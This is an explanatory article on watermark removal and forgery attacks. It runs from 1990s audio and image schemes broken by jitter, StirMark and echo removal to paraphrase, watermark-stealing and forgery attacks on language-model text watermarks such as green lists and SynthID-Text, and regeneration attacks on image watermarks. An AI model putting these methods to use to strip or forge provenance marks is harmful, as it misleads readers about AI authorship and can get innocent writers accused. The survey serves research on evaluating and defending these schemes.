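# Watermark removal attacks and doubts about watermarking AI-generated content

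## What is a hidden watermark, and how were the first ones broken?

A digital watermark is a hidden signal in a picture, a recording or a text that lets a program recognise where the content came from. Record companies and film studios adopted the idea in the 1990s, when digital media let people make perfect copies cheaply, and AI companies now put watermarks into the text and images that their models generate. The name comes from the marks that paper makers have used since the thirteenth century to tell their sheets apart.

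People have doubted digital watermarks almost since they were invented. In *Attacks on Copyright Marking Systems* (1998), the Cambridge computer scientists Petitcolas, Anderson and Kuhn defeated most of the schemes then on sale or in the research literature, usually with changes too small to see or hear.

### Mark, key and detector

Patchwork is an early scheme for watermarking pictures, described here in simplified form with invented numbers. A secret value, the key, seeds a random number generator, which picks 40,000 pairs of pixels from a greyscale picture. The embedding program makes the first pixel in each pair two steps brighter and the second two steps darker, on a scale of 256 steps. The detector uses the same key to find the same pairs, subtracts the second pixel's brightness from the first's in each pair, and adds up the differences.

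In an unmarked picture these differences roughly cancel. If the difference between two random pixels has a standard deviation of 100 steps, the total over 40,000 pairs will typically differ from zero by about 100 × √40,000, or 20,000. The mark adds 4 to every pair and therefore 160,000 to the total, which is eight standard deviations above chance, or a z-score of 8. The detector reports a mark when the z-score passes a threshold. With a threshold of 4, it will wrongly flag about 3 in 100,000 unmarked pictures, which is its false positive rate. A higher threshold would flag fewer unmarked pictures, but it would also make a damaged mark easier to miss.

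Robustness is how well a mark survives changes to the content, accidental or deliberate. Faint random noise has little effect on this mark, because the noise averages out over so many pairs. But cutting a single column of pixels off the left edge moves every remaining pixel over by one place. The detector then compares the wrong pixels, and the total drops back to chance, even though nearly all of the two-step changes are still in the picture.

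That cut is a removal attack, which makes the detector miss the watermark while the picture stays as useful as before. Forgery, also called spoofing, makes unmarked content pass as marked. A watermarking scheme may resist one of these attacks but not the other. *Discovering Spoofing Attempts on Language Model Watermarks* (Gloaguen, Jovanović and colleagues, 2024) studies forgery in AI-written text, where an outsider who can imitate a company's watermark can make any text appear to come from that company's model.

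Watermarks also differ from signed metadata, such as C2PA Content Credentials, which is a cryptographically signed note about origin attached to a file. The signature reveals any change to the note but cannot prevent someone from deleting it. *Digital Watermarking Security* adds that ordinary format conversion can also remove such headers. A watermark is appealing because it is embedded in the content itself.

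### What the record industry asked for

In June 1997 the International Federation of the Phonographic Industry (IFPI), the record companies' trade body, invited proposals for an audio mark that could be used to provide evidence against pirates, track broadcasts and control copying. The mark had to carry 20 bits per second without affecting the sound. It had to survive two rounds of conversion to analogue and back, a steady stretch or squeeze of 10%, MPEG compression, added noise, tone-control distortion of up to 15 decibels, and the addition of a second mark from the same system. There also had to be no other way to remove or alter the mark without making the recording unusable.

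Engineers can test a list of distortions one at a time, but the "no other way" in the final condition includes any attack an opponent may think of next.

The simplest schemes of the period fell far short of this standard. They wrote the mark into the least significant bits of each pixel or sound sample, which affect the image or sound least and which almost any filter destroys. Many also relied on nobody knowing where to look, which breaks Kerckhoffs' principle, a nineteenth-century rule of cryptography that security should depend on a secret key and never on a secret method. Better schemes, such as Patchwork, use a key to choose where the mark goes, and the Cambridge group began with audio marks of this kind.

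### Knocking the detector out of step

In the first attack, called jitter, Petitcolas and colleagues cut a recording into chunks of 500 samples, deleted or duplicated one sample at random in each, and rejoined the chunks. After filtering, the change was almost imperceptible even in classical music, but the detector could no longer locate the marked bits.

A more refined version resampled each chunk slightly faster or slower. The ear's sense of pitch limits how much the speed can change. Listeners notice a change of about 0.1% in a pure tone, which by the paper's formula would allow roughly one added or dropped sample in 2,000. Real sounds tolerate larger changes, and the group altered up to one sample in 50 on a voice recording without any audible effect.

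Jitter also defeats most simple spread-spectrum marks, which in theory look much more robust. A spread-spectrum mark is a long, faint, noise-like sequence of pluses and minuses, derived from the key and added across the whole signal. To find it, the detector multiplies the recording by the same sequence and sums the products. Where the hidden sequence matches the detector's, the products add up, so over thousands of samples the detector can find a mark far weaker than the music. Armies had used the technique since the 1940s because jamming and noise barely affect it. But it works only if the detector's sequence lines up exactly with the hidden one. If they are misaligned by even one sample, the pluses and minuses match only by chance, and the sum falls to about zero.

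Random jitter also makes the slippage hard to undo. A recording at 44,100 samples per second has about 88 chunks of 500 samples every second. If additions and deletions are equally likely, the offset follows a random walk and has typically drifted by about 30 samples after ten seconds, along a different path each time. No single correction realigns the whole recording. The same idea worked on pictures. The group deleted some columns of pixels and duplicated others to keep the size constant, and the detector of SysCoP, a commercial product, found no valid watermark.

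### StirMark

Image watermarks that survived rotation, resizing or compression alone tended to fail when these were combined. Kuhn wrote a program, StirMark, to exploit this. It introduces the errors an image would pick up from being printed on a good printer and scanned again (Kuhn, 1997, *StirMark*). The program moves the corners of the image by small random amounts, which slightly stretches, shears, shifts and rotates it. Later versions also bend the image, most at the centre and hardly at all at the edges, and add a fine ripple of displacement. The program then resamples the image, computing new pixel values for the displaced grid, and slightly changes the brightness values. Medium JPEG compression at the end makes the attack more effective.

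Combinations are much harder to resist because detectors have more trouble correcting for them. If a detector expects a rotation, it can try different angles, or the designer can hide the mark in a mathematical form that rotation doesn't change. One proposal of the time used such a form to handle rotation and scaling together. A random bend moves each part of the picture by a slightly different amount, so there is no single angle or scale to find.

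The best-documented case is a method from the electronics company NEC that was among the most respected of its day. It takes the 1,000 strongest frequency components of a picture, v₁ to v₁₀₀₀, and multiplies each by (1 + 0.1 × wᵢ), where the wᵢ are random numbers from a bell curve and together form the mark W. These components carry the picture's main visible content, so an attacker cannot remove them without visibly damaging it. The detector compares the picture being tested with the original, which it needs in order to estimate the mark. It then computes the similarity between this estimate, W′, and W as W·W′ / √(W′·W′). For a marked photograph of King's College Chapel, the similarity was 21.08 before processing with StirMark and 3.74 afterward, well below the decision threshold.

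The test used one photograph, and traces of the mark survived in it. If the random numbers have the usual mean of zero and variance of one, the similarity score behaves like a z-score, and an unrelated picture would reach 3.74 only about once in ten thousand tries. A lower threshold would have caught the traces but produced more false positives. NEC's detector also has the original, so its operator could try to line the two pictures up before measuring their similarity. The result is stronger evidence of a weakness in the detector's design than of the mark's removal.

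In September 1998, *Weaknesses of copyright marking systems* (Petitcolas and Anderson, 1998) provided broader evidence by testing six products on five pictures each. The tests used the strongest marks that did not obviously damage the pictures. A score of 20 means the mark survived every time.

| Change to the picture | Digimarc | SureSign | EikonaMark | JK_PGS | Giovanni | SysCoP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
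| Filtering | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 12 | 16 |
| JPEG compression | 11.2 | 14.4 | 18 | 9.2 | 2.4 | 11.6 |
| Scaling | 14 | 20 | 0 | 0 | 12.7 | 0 |
| Cropping | 20 | 20 | 0 | 8 | 3 | 0 |
| Rotation and scaling | 16.7 | 12 | 0 | 0.7 | 2 | 0 |
| StirMark 1.0 | 16 | 16 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| StirMark 2.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Three of the products failed after even a change of size, so StirMark was hardly needed to defeat them. The case for combining distortions rests on Digimarc and SureSign. Both survived most single edits and mostly survived StirMark 1.0, but they scored zero against version 2.2, which added bending. Kuhn had earlier reported that the first version could remove the marks of every tool the group had found "more or less reliably", especially when followed by JPEG compression. The table suggests that this overstated how well the attack worked against the two best products.

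### Mosaics and echoes

One attack evades detection without changing any pixels. Some companies ran crawlers, programs that download pictures from the web and check them for a client's mark. The Cambridge group cut a marked picture into small tiles and placed them side by side on a web page. A browser displays the tiles as one seamless picture, identical to the marked one, but the crawler checks each tile separately. Any mark needs some minimum area, since nobody can hide a meaningful message in one pixel, so small enough tiles will always defeat a detector that checks files one by one. The mark's designer can only try to make that area so small that the attack becomes impractical. A crawler could instead assemble the page as a browser does, but it would still miss pictures behind a payment form unless it bought them.

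Echo hiding, an audio scheme, was the serious exception to these failures. It adds an echo between half a millisecond and two milliseconds after the sound, too soon for people to hear, and uses one delay to represent a one and another to represent a zero. Jitter does little harm because the sound and its echo are so close that they mostly shift together.

Petitcolas and colleagues had to build a separate attack for echo-based watermarks. An echo of relative strength α and delay τ turns a signal x(t) into x(t) + αx(t − τ). This multiplies the signal's power spectrum by 1 + 2α cos(2πfτ) + α², a regular ripple whose spacing depends on τ. Taking the logarithm turns the multiplication into an addition, and the spectrum of that logarithm has a peak at τ. The scheme's own decoder finds the echo in much the same way. Once the attacker knows the delay, they still need the echo's strength to subtract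 it. A random guess at the strength did not work well, so the group repeated the search, adjusting the estimate each time, until their program could detect no echo.

Another audio attack used a technique for restoring old gramophone records, in which software replaces a scratch with an estimate based on the sound around it. Petitcolas and Anderson (1999), in *Evaluation of copyright marking systems*, applied this to an entire marked recording, replacing each short block in turn except those at the two ends. Afterwards, the Blue Spike product they tested could not detect its mark in any of four test clips. Regeneration attacks on AI image watermarks use the same principle with much stronger models.

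### Failures outside the signal

PictureMarc, the most widely used picture watermark, was built into Adobe Photoshop. Each customer had a public ID and a two-digit password. The first attack on PictureMarc to circulate on the internet targeted the password check rather than the embedded signal. An anonymous attacker found that the program checked the password on the user's own machine, where anyone with the right skills could switch the check off. They could then mark pictures in another customer's name or overwrite an existing mark with a new one. Making the signal more robust would not have prevented this forgery.

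Craver, Memon, Yeo and Yeung described a deeper problem in *Can invisible watermarks resolve rightful ownerships?*. Suppose the owner of a picture d adds a watermark w and publishes d + w. A pirate invents a mark w′, subtracts it from the published picture, and presents d + w − w′ as the "original". Adding w′ to this gives exactly the published picture, as the pirate's claim requires. The owner's true original also differs from the pirate's fake one by w′ − w, so comparing the two reveals the pirate's mark in the owner's private file. The owner can make the same argument about w, so the files alone can't establish who came first.

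Craver and his co-authors wanted schemes that nobody could run backwards like this. Petitcolas and colleagues concluded instead that a watermark needs a larger system around it, with timestamps or a notary to record who registered what and when. Their remedy seems sounder, because a watermark alone doesn't show when it was added.

The last warning is that if anyone can run the detector, an attacker can keep making small changes to a picture until the answer flips from "marked" to "unmarked". Petitcolas, Anderson and Kuhn (1999), in *Information Hiding*, credit Cox and colleagues with a more systematic version, in which the attacker finds a picture on the boundary between the two answers and explores it pixel by pixel to learn which changes matter. The attacker needs neither the key nor any knowledge of the method. Designers can add randomness to the detector's answers or make each answer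 slow to compute, but the Cambridge group found neither satisfactory without tamper-resistant hardware. A central detection service can at least limit the number of queries.

Anyone can check a digital signature on a document, but only the key holder can create one. In 1998 nobody knew how to build the hidden equivalent, a watermark that anyone could read but only the key holder could remove. This was a problem for the planned copy protection of DVDs, which required a detector in every player. Eight years later, the technology policy blog Freedom to Tinker (2006) still classed every copy-protection use of watermarks as weak, partly for this reason.

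### No general solution

Petitcolas and colleagues concluded that no system could meet all of IFPI's requirements, because one that was robust enough would carry far too little data. They argued that many pieces of music contain only a few bits of information per second, so hiding 20 bits per second was very ambitious when an opponent was free to distort the recording. They left open whether any scheme could withstand a distortion chosen specifically to defeat it. Theorists have since addressed that question with an impossibility theorem.

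They still thought workable schemes were probably feasible for most realistic uses, though they expected no general solution. In their view, people had treated marking as one abstract problem when it was "a whole constellation of them". For example, an advertiser who wants to check that a radio station played an advertisement needs a mark that survives ordinary reception, but nobody is trying to remove it. Designers would have to choose in each case between robustness and the amount of data the mark carries. They also suspected that recognising a distorted mark was harder than inserting one. They expected progress to come as it had in cryptography, where people proposed ciphers, others broke them, and better ones followed.

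StirMark became a tool in that process. Until then, designers had each tested with their own pictures and edits, so nobody could compare their claims of robustness. In 1999, Petitcolas and Anderson proposed a common procedure. The tester embeds the strongest mark that keeps the picture above a fixed quality, applies a standard list of distortions, and counts a success only if the detector recovers the whole message without error. According to the information hiding homepage's *Stirmark Benchmark 4.0*, version 3.1 made the first such benchmark possible in January 1999, and a later rewrite let researchers add their own marks and attacks.

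Early results show some improvement in watermarks' resistance to attack. A newer Digimarc product survived random geometric distortion in 17% of trials, up from zero for its predecessor, though the test conditions had changed. SureSign and a tool from the University of Geneva still scored zero. The Geneva group had made its method resistant to shearing, and the researcher Johnson had presented a way to recover watermarks from images after a StirMark attack.

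### The music industry's challenge

In September 2000 the Secure Digital Music Initiative (SDMI), a consortium of music companies, invited the public to break four audio watermarks within about three weeks. Entrants received one song with and without the mark, a second song with the mark only, and access to an online detector that would judge their attempts to clean the second song. Craver, McGregor and colleagues defeated all four, as they describe in *Reading Between the Lines*. For one, they measured how marking had changed the first song and undid the same change in the second. They defeated another by slightly warping the song's timing, never shifting the music by more than about 0.6 milliseconds, a method similar to the 1998 jitter attack. SDMI's detector accepted every entry, though it remained disputed whether all of the attacked songs would satisfy expert listeners. The team had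 turned down the prize money, which required confidentiality, so that they could publish. In April 2001 a lawyer for SDMI wrote that publication could expose them to legal action under US copyright law, as Stereophile's *SDMI Applies Legal Pressure to Suppress Hacks* reported, and they withdrew the paper from a workshop that month. They first presented it in public that August, at the USENIX Security Symposium in Washington. Their colleague Edward Felten called the presentation a partial victory, according to IT World Canada.

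## Does a watermark in AI-written text survive rewriting?

The watermarks that the record industry tested were changes to pixels and sound samples too small for people to notice. Text cannot be marked this way, because a reader can see every altered letter. Designers of text watermarks therefore hide the signal in the language model's choice of words as it generates the text.

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it scores every token in its vocabulary, which typically has 50,000 or more. A standard formula turns the scores into probabilities, and the program draws the next token at random according to them. After "The weather was cold and", "wet" and "windy" may be about equally likely, so chance determines which one appears.

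### Green lists

In *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (2023), Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues proposed the scheme that researchers attack in most later experiments. Before choosing each token, the program hashes the preceding token with a secret key to get a random-looking number that is always the same for the same input. It seeds a random number generator with this number and uses it to colour a fraction γ of the vocabulary green and the rest red. The program then adds a constant δ to the score of every green token and chooses the next token as usual. With δ = 2, a green token becomes about 7.4 times as likely as a red one that had the same score.

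When only one word fits, its score is so much higher than the others that the watermark's bonus doesn't affect the choice. "Barack" is almost always followed by "Obama", whatever colours the words are assigned. This protects the quality of the text but leaves hardly any watermark in predictable passages. In one failure published by Kirchenbauer and colleagues, the model reproduced a sports report nearly word for word, and the z-score was −1.13.

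The detector needs the key but not the model. It recreates the colours at each position, counts the green tokens G among the T tokens of the text, and computes

z = (G − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ)).

With a detection threshold of 4, γ = 0.25 and δ = 2, the detector identified 99.4% of about 500 watermarked passages of 200 tokens each and flagged none of the human-written passages.

Suppose a watermarked passage of 200 tokens contains 110 green ones, where chance would give 50. Its z-score is 9.8. Someone who doesn't know the key then replaces half the tokens. The 100 that remain include about 55 green ones, and the 100 new ones add about 25 by chance, so the count falls to 80 and the z-score to 4.9. The table extends this arithmetic to heavier rewriting and a longer text, assuming tokens are independent.

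| Tokens replaced | Green tokens out of 200 | z-score, 200 tokens | z-score, 2,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 110 | 9.8 | 31.0 |
| Half | 80 | 4.9 | 15.5 |
| 85% | 59 | 1.5 | 4.6 |

The longer text does better because the surplus of green tokens grows in proportion to T, while chance variation grows only with √T.

Real edits do more damage than the table shows, because each token's colour depends on the token before it, so changing one token can also change the colour of the next. If the replaced half of the tokens is scattered at random, only a quarter of the positions still hold an original token that follows its original neighbour. The expected green count is then 65 and the z-score 2.4, below the threshold. If the editor replaces whole sentences and leaves others alone, the z-score stays close to 4.9.

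Kirchenbauer and colleagues tested whether a watermark survives when a smaller language model replaces randomly chosen words. They measured detection by AUROC, the probability that a detector scores a random marked text above a random human one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Replacing 10% of the words lowered AUROC by only 0.01. Replacing 30% removed the mark more often but tripled the text's perplexity, a measure of how poorly another language model predicts the text and a rough guide to its awkwardness. They expected a stronger model to paraphrase better, but argued that an attacker with an unmarked model as good as the marked one would have no reason to use the marked one.

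### Rewording again and again

That argument leaves out an attacker who wants the content of a strong model and has a weaker one that can reword it. Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023) tested this paraphrase attack in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* They gave a watermarked model about the first 300 tokens of each of 1,000 news articles, and it wrote about 300 more. The next 300 tokens of the original articles served as the human-written texts for comparison. A paraphrasing model then reworded each watermarked passage as a whole, repeating the process on its own output for up to five rounds. Five rounds took about 36 seconds per passage and required neither the key nor the detector.

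At a 1% false positive rate, the detector caught 99.8% of the watermarked passages before the attack. Rewording them once reduced this to 80.7%, or to 54.6% when a general chat model did the rewording. Two rounds brought it below 50% in every setting, and five brought it below 20%. An attacker who could also query the detector and keep the lowest-scoring version cut detection to 4.0% for a smaller watermarked model. On passages of 50 or 100 tokens, the detector ended up doing no better than guessing.

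There is weaker evidence that the reworded passages stayed as useful as the originals. Human raters gave 89% of the paraphrasing model's versions one of the top two marks for grammar, but only 70% for preserving the content, and the second-highest mark allowed minor factual errors. In one example, repeated paraphrasing by the chat model turned a report about Ireland's under-19 women's football team into one about Northern Ireland's, changed its victories over Bulgaria and Greece to victories over Spain and Scotland, and moved the match from Aberystwyth to Cardiff. Such changes would matter to a student or a journalist, though hardly to a spammer. Sadasivan and colleagues expected the loss of quality to shrink as paraphrasing models improved, which is plausible because the ones they used were small even for 2023.

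### How much text does the detector need?

Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023), in *On the Reliability of Watermarks for Large Language Models*, replied that a detector should be judged by how much text it needs. People and models that reword a passage tend to carry over some of its phrases, so a slight surplus of green tokens remains. If the green share is γ(1 + ε), where ε measures the surplus, the detector can expect to reach a z-score of z after

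T = z²(1 − γ) / (γε²)

tokens. In the 85% row of the table ε is 0.18, and a z-score of 4 takes about 1,500 tokens. Halving the surplus quadruples the text needed.

"On the Reliability of Watermarks for Large Language Models" reports that after one rewording by GPT-3.5 or a paraphrasing model, the detector's AUROC stayed above 0.85 at 200 tokens and above 0.9 at 600. Fourteen graduate students also reworded marked passages by hand, with $100 gift certificates offered to those who removed the mark best. They removed it more effectively than either model, but the detector still found it in their versions after about 800 tokens on average, at a false positive rate of 1 in 100,000.

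The two groups' results conflict less than their titles suggest, partly because the tests differed. Sadasivan and colleagues used 300 tokens and up to five rewordings, while the reply's main experiments used longer texts and a single rewording. The reply also reports its results for machine rewording as AUROC, which can stay high while a detector with a strict threshold misses many texts. Longer text restores detection after a given rewrite, but 800 tokens is roughly 600 English words, longer than most product reviews, emails or social media posts. An attacker can also reword the text again. Each rewording reduces the surplus, and the length of text needed for detection grows with the inverse square of the remaining surplus.

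*LLM Self-Recognition* (2026) compared the original green-list scheme with a signal added by steering a model's internal activations, and found the steering signal more robust to paraphrasing, especially in free-form writing.

### A limit on detectors

Sadasivan and colleagues also proved an upper limit on how well any detector can separate AI text from human text:

AUROC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2.

TV, the total variation distance, is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two sources assign to the same set of texts. It is 0 if the sources are identical and 1 if they never produce the same text. At any threshold, the share of AI texts that the detector flags is at most 1, and it can exceed the share of human texts flagged by at most TV. The right-hand side of the formula is the area under the highest ROC curve that satisfies both limits. A distance of 0.2 caps AUROC at 0.68.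 Catching 90% of AI text at a 1% false positive rate requires a distance of at least 0.89.

Pessimists argue that better models imitate people more closely, which shrinks the total variation distance (TV) between AI and human text. Sadasivan and colleagues estimated this distance for four sizes of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, and found that it fell as the models grew. They had to sort the vocabulary into five classes and compare sequences of classes to make the estimate feasible, so it is a rough guide to real text.

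The limit may not matter for watermarks, because a watermark deliberately makes a model's output different from human writing in a way that the key reveals. Sadasivan and colleagues acknowledge that TV can then be close to 1, which allows almost perfect detection under the formula. Kirchenbauer and colleagues had raised a related objection, that a model that draws its words with a pseudorandom generator can produce only certain texts, and a person would almost never write one of them exactly. Sadasivan and colleagues responded with a second theorem, which shows that no detector with a feasible running time gains more than a negligible advantage from this if the detector doesn't know the generator's seed. A watermark detector has the key, and an AI company's customers cannot change it, so the theorem doesn't apply to ordinary watermark detection.

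They also applied the limit to paraphrasing. If a machine rewords a passage much as people would, a detector must flag both kinds of rewording at nearly the same rate. They concluded that either the machine can remove the mark or the detector will falsely accuse some people. But someone who rewords a marked passage is working from AI text, and the students' versions did keep traces of the mark. Flagging both the human and machine versions of such a passage would be correct and consistent with the theorem.

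More text also raises the limit on how well a detector can perform. *Towards Possibilities & Impossibilities of AI-generated Text Detection* (2023) explains that the distance between the two sources approaches 1 exponentially fast as the number of independent samples grows. Sadasivan and colleagues object that sentences in one document are not independent, and that a teacher can't ask a student for several essays just to run the test.

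### Stealing and forging the mark

Forgery threatens a company's reputation and could get an innocent writer accused. Sadasivan and colleagues forged the green-list watermark by querying a marked model a million times and recording which words followed which, using only 181 common English words. Words that appeared unusually often after a given word were probably on the green list for that word. A tool then showed a human writer the likely green words as they wrote. The detector's AUROC fell from 99.8% to 1.3%, far below the 50% expected from guessing, because the forged human texts almost always scored higher than text from the marked model.

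A designer can make the lists harder to learn by having each token's colour depend on several preceding tokens, but each edit then disturbs the colours of several later tokens, which makes the watermark easier to remove. Kirchenbauer and colleagues recommended a variant meant to reduce this trade-off. *Watermark Stealing in Large Language Models* (Jovanović, Staab and Vechev, 2024) showed that this variant could be both forged and removed. The attacker collected answers from the watermarked model and compared how often each token followed a given context with how often it did so in an ordinary model's answers. A high ratio suggested a green token. The attacker's own model could then favour such tokens to forge the watermark or avoid them to remove it.

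The queries were a one-time cost of less than $50, and the forgeries succeeded more than 80% of the time. The stolen rules also helped remove the mark. On long texts, a standard paraphrasing model almost never removed this variant's mark without them, which agrees with Kirchenbauer's reply, but it succeeded more than 80% of the time with them. The attacker knew how the scheme worked but did not have the key, the detector or any unmarked text from the target model. Length therefore protects a mark only while its rules stay secret. *Beyond A Fixed Seal* (2026) has since proposed a more flexible attack, which adapts how it combines its clues about the colours instead of weighting them in one fixed way, as the 2024 program did.

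Using several keys at random makes the watermark's rules harder to steal. In *No free lunch in LLM watermarking* (Pang, 2024), three keys reduced the success rate of stealing from 91% to 13%, and more than seven reduced it almost to zero. But the effects of many keys average out, so an attacker who repeats the same prompt can estimate the model's unmarked word probabilities and sample words from those. With more than seven keys, this attack removed the watermark in over 97% of cases. Pang suggests limiting how fast each user can send queries, which hinders both attacks.

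The simplest forgery doesn't require stealing the watermark's rules. Pang took watermarked passages and had another model change fewer than three words in each to make the statement false. One edit changed an early computer from 1,000 times faster than its rivals to 1,000 times slower. About 94% of the altered passages still had detection scores above 4. A watermark that survives light editing will also survive malicious edits this small, so a robust watermark can't authenticate what a text says.

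### SynthID-Text in Gemini and Claude

*Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (Dathathri, See and colleagues, 2024) describes SynthID-Text, Google DeepMind's watermark. The watermark changes only the source of the randomness that picks among the likely words, and adds no bonus to any score. A hash of the key and the last four tokens gives every token in the vocabulary a series of values, each 0 or 1. The program draws candidates from the model's own probabilities and pairs them off in a knockout tournament. The token with the higher first value wins in the first round, the token with the higher second value wins in the second, and so on, with ties broken at random. The experiments generally used 30 rounds. The final winner becomes the next token, and the detector averages these values over the whole text.

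If two words are equally likely and there is a single round, each word wins half the time over many different seeds, so the model's preferences don't change. But half the pairs contain both words, and in those the winner has the higher of two random values. This raises the winner's average value across all pairs to 0.625, compared with 0.5 in unmarked text. If only one word is possible, the average stays at 0.5 and there is no watermark to detect. Dathathri and colleagues note that larger and more advanced models tend to be more certain of their next word, which leaves less room for the watermark.

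Scattered edits should harm this design more than they harm green lists. A token keeps its original values only if it and the four tokens before it are intact. If someone replaces half the tokens at random, that leaves about 1 position in 32, compared with 1 in 4 when the colour depends on a single predecessor. Paraphrases usually keep some longer phrases, so the real loss is smaller. But when Sadasivan and colleagues tested a related watermark, which also leaves word probabilities unchanged, its detection rate fell from 98.8% to 53.2% after one rewording and 26.4% after five. In *Google's LLM Watermarking System is Vulnerable to Layer Inflation Attack*, Omidi, Dong and Wang proved that averaging the values makes SynthID-Text vulnerable when the number of rounds increases. They built an attack on that weakness and say it breaks the system completely. The proof covers only averaging, and Dathathri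 and colleagues describe other ways of scoring a text.

Google adopted SynthID-Text for its Gemini models after a live trial on nearly 20 million responses found no loss of quality. Google DeepMind (2024) conceded at the time that SynthID-Text "isn't a silver bullet".

In August 2026 Anthropic announced that new Claude models would carry a version of the same watermark to comply with EU rules. It has since extended the mark to many older models, though on six of them the mark may be unreliable if a developer changes the sampling settings, according to Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content*.

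According to Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026), short passages contain too few word choices for a reliable result, and factual text has fewer still. After "Isaac Newton's most famous work was called Principia", for example, only "Mathematica" fits. If Claude corrects just the grammar of a human text, the mark can exist only in the corrections, which may be too few to register. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) warned that press officers who use Claude to clean up or translate their own drafts could leave an AI signature on them. The risk is real for translations, where Claude chooses every word, and much smaller for light proofreading. In either case, the mark doesn't show whether Claude wrote the text or heavily edited it.

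Anthropic expects light editing to leave some of the mark in place, but says that a complete rewrite that replaces every word will erase it. It adds that such a text is arguably no longer AI-generated, which is fair if a person did the rewriting, but much less so if another model did. The mark can also be lost without a complete rewrite. Anthropic's help page lists heavy editing, paraphrasing and translation among the reasons a mark may be undetectable. The machine learning researcher Sebastian Raschka likewise thinks that moderate to severe rewording by a model that doesn't watermark its output would remove the mark. He says the writing might suffer, since the attacker doesn't know which words carry the mark and must change many. Anthropic has given no detection rates for any of these cases.

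Programs advertised as removing Claude's watermark appeared within days of the announcement. Most stripped metadata from files or deleted hidden characters from text. Stripping metadata does remove the signed note that Claude attaches to images and other files. But the text watermark lies entirely in the choice of words, which these programs did not change. Nobody had shown that any of the programs removed the text watermark.

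## Can an image watermark be removed without spoiling the image?

Designers can watermark an image either by adding a faint pattern to the finished picture, as Patchwork did, or by building the mark into the process that generates it.

Google's SynthID for images adds a watermark to finished pictures. *SynthID-Image* (Gowal, Bunel and colleagues, 2025) describes two neural networks, an encoder that slightly alters the pixels and a decoder that scores how likely any picture is to carry the mark. Training applies random crops, rotations, compression and other edits to the marked pictures before decoding, so the encoder learns patterns that survive them. The encoder does not depend on the model that made the picture, so one detector can cover all of Google's image generators. By October 2025 Google had marked more than ten billion images and video frames.

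The other kind of watermark depends on how diffusion models work. These models start from random noise and remove it step by step, usually in a compressed version of the picture called the latent, which a decoder then turns into pixels. Tree-Ring hides a pattern of concentric rings in the frequencies of the starting noise. Its detector runs the generator backwards to estimate that noise, then measures the average distance between the relevant frequencies and the ring pattern, with a small distance indicating a mark. Stable Signature instead alters the decoder so that every picture it produces contains the same hidden message. Its detector reads the bits and counts how many match. With a 32-bit message, an unmarked picture matches 16 bits on average, and a threshold of 23 matches gives a false positive rate of about 1%.

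### Drowning the mark in noise

An invisible mark has to be faint, and regeneration attacks exploit this. The attacker adds enough random noise to the marked picture or its latent representation to drown out the mark. A generative model then restores a plausible clean picture. The model can redraw ordinary edges and textures because its training pictures were full of them, but those pictures did not contain the mark.

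Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Invisible Image Watermarks Are Provably Removable Using Generative AI*, proved that this works against every possible detector, including one that has the key. Let Δ be the distance between the marked and unmarked versions of a picture, computed as the square root of the sum of squared pixel differences. Let L be the factor by which conversion to the latent stretches or shrinks that distance, and σ the strength of the noise. At a false positive rate of ε, the detector misses at least this share of marked pictures:

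Φ(Φ⁻¹(1 − ε) − LΔ/σ)

Here Φ(z) is the probability that a value from a standard bell curve falls below z. Once noise is added, telling the marked version from the unmarked one is at least as hard as guessing which of two bell curves produced a single number, when both curves have width σ and their centres are LΔ apart. The restoration step cannot make detection easier, because it starts from the noisy version and adds no information about the mark. If σ equals LΔ, a detector with a 1% false positive rate catches at most 9% of marked pictures. With a third of that noise, the limit rises to 75%.

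A second theorem, on image quality, shows that if a model can restore a noisy unmarked picture to within some distance of the original, it can do the same for the marked version, with a higher risk of failure. At σ = LΔ, a failure rate of one in a million rises to at most 0.3%. But the theorem doesn't guarantee that any model restores pictures well at the noise level the attack needs. The attack is therefore practical only if the mark changes the picture so slightly that a little noise is enough to remove it. Zhao and colleagues also concede that a mark designed to exploit the attacker's neural network could make L large, and so better resist attacks that use such networks.

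The researchers tested four schemes that mark finished pictures, using 500 photographs and 500 AI-generated images, and never queried a detector. Regeneration removed more than 99% of the marks from three of the schemes. The fourth, StegaStamp, lost its marks only under heavy noise, which also reduced image quality. By the paper's figures, StegaStamp's marks are much stronger, typically changing a pixel by about 10 brightness steps out of 256, compared with two or three for the other schemes, and they visibly blur the picture.

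The proof doesn't cover Tree-Ring because different starting noise can change a picture's layout. The versions with and without the rings may both suit the user's request but differ in most of their pixels, which makes Δ very large. Adding enough noise to satisfy the theorem would wipe out the picture's content along with the watermark. Tree-Ring resisted regeneration in Zhao and colleagues' tests, but it could still be vulnerable to other attacks.

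### The removal contest and UnMarker

*Erasing the Invisible*, a contest at the 2024 NeurIPS conference, scored attackers on watermark removal and image quality. *First-Place Solution to NeurIPS 2024 Invisible Watermark Removal Challenge* (2025) describes two tracks with 300 watermarked images each. Entrants in one track knew the watermarking algorithm but not its parameters, and in the other they knew neither. The detection score was the share of images still flagged at a 0.1% false positive rate. The quality score combined eight measures, some based on pixel differences and others on how a viewer would judge the result. Entrants could check their scores up to five times a day on each track, which gave them limited feedback from the detector.

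The team that came fifth out of 65 removed StegaStamp's mark from all 150 of its test pictures, with a quality-loss score of 0.130, according to *Watermark Overwriting Attack on StegaStamp algorithm* (2025). StegaStamp had been the hardest of Zhao's four schemes to remove, so knowing the algorithm appears to make removal much easier.

UnMarker, presented at a leading security conference in 2025, needs neither that knowledge nor a detector. It repeatedly adjusts the pixels to change the strength of different spatial frequencies in the image while limiting visible change. *DeMark* (2026), which proposes a rival attack, reports that UnMarker takes up to five minutes per image and noticeably reduces its quality.

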